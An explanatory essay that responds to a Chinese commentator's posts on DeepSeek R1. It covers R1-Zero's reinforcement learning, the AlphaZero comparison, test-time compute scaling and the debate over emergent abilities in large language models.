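Li Wei is right that much of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but DeepSeek had more trouble than he suggests. R1-Zero's training kept its answers correct. However, ArthurChiao notes that its output was hard to read and mixed languages, and that DeepSeek added a small set of fine-tuning examples to deal with this. DeepSeek says the finished R1 went through two stages of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning.

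Li Wei also compares R1-Zero to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. The comparison holds for the chains of thought, which no person wrote for R1-Zero to copy. But AlphaZero started from random play, while R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a large part of what people have written, and people also supplied the correct answers. R1-Zero needed that earlier training because if all the attempts at a question fail, they all get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Li Wei's description of the method as large-scale supervised learning is misleading for the same reason, since in supervised learning the model is given the right answer even when it could never have found it.

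### Is slow thinking an illusion?

In his post on the new reasoning paradigm, Li Wei calls R1's slow thinking an "illusion". He argues that the model still produces one token after another in a pattern that training has fixed, and that it doesn't explore alternative moves as AlphaGo did. He is right that R1 produces one token at a time, but the working it writes can contribute to the answer. R1 has 61 layers, so if it answers at once, its calculation has 61 steps. If it first writes a thousand tokens of working, the answer can build on a thousand more passes through those layers, because attention gives the model access to everything written so far. R1 can also check a result and try another approach within a single stream of text.

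His main argument in that post is about how far such models can improve. He saw no way for a user to get a better answer by giving the model more computing time, and so no "scaling law" for the time a model spends answering. He expected advocates to reply that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth a week of computing. He objected that no one had yet shown that models could handle such problems, and that extreme cases are poor evidence for a general law. The second objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable models are at the time.

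Less than three weeks later, he had partly changed his mind. In the post on three-stage scaling, he describes trying OpenAI's "deep research" button, which had the model work for up to ten minutes instead of one or two and produced different results. He took this as an early sign of the missing law. The evidence was weaker than he thought, because OpenAI ran deep research on a version of o3 that it had trained specially for browsing, so he wasn't seeing the same model given more time. The o3-mini model he was already using offered better evidence, since it came with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort.

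He calls the three stages (pretraining, later training and use) a relay race, and compares the effort to the Chinese fable of an old man who sets out to dig away two mountains and trusts his descendants to finish. He was describing a slide with three curves behind a "Mr. Huang", probably Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Nvidia's Briski lists the same three stages in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*. The relay comparison fits the first two stages well, with the weights as the baton, but not the third, because using a model doesn't change its weights.

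### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's smaller versions, for instance, could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the version with 13 billion weights did clearly better. No post by Li Wei on the idea turned up, but he quotes a summary by a Professor Bai, presumably Bai Shuo, that offers an explanation. According to Bai, language ability emerges first because text is dense with linguistic knowledge. Common sense is sparser, so it takes more computing power to learn, and logical reasoning is sparser still.

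The earlier arithmetic makes this plausible. If subject-verb agreement matters at one token in a thousand and some step of logic at one in a million, a model has to be trained on a thousand times as much text to get as many examples of the logic. Bai's explanation accounts for the order in which abilities arrive, but not for sudden jumps, since the number of examples grows steadily.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute many of the jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. When the three researchers used measures that give partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared. The jump still matters to users, who can't do much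 with a nearly correct sum.

Despite the criticism, the January 2026 version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek‑R1* (2025) still cites the 2022 work for the view that reasoning emerges in large enough models. Other researchers have concentrated on forecasting. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) reports a much cheaper way to predict how the largest models will perform, using methods borrowed from educational testing.

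DeepSeek-AI also uses "emerge" for habits that a model develops during reinforcement learning without changing size, such as checking its own work. Li Wei is enthusiastic about these "Aha moments" and takes them as proof that "machines can indeed autonomously learn". Pretraining may contribute more to them than he allows, since Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek's base model already produced such moments before reinforcement learning.

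The ability that impressed Li Wei most was R1's skill at writing classical Chinese poetry and imitating the writer Lu Xun. He credits DeepSeek with transferring the model's chain of thought from mathematics to literature, but he also suspects that its Chinese data was unusually good. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on tasks other than reasoning, and one of its reinforcement learning stages aimed at human preferences. Any of these could have improved the poems, and he cites no test that separates their effects.
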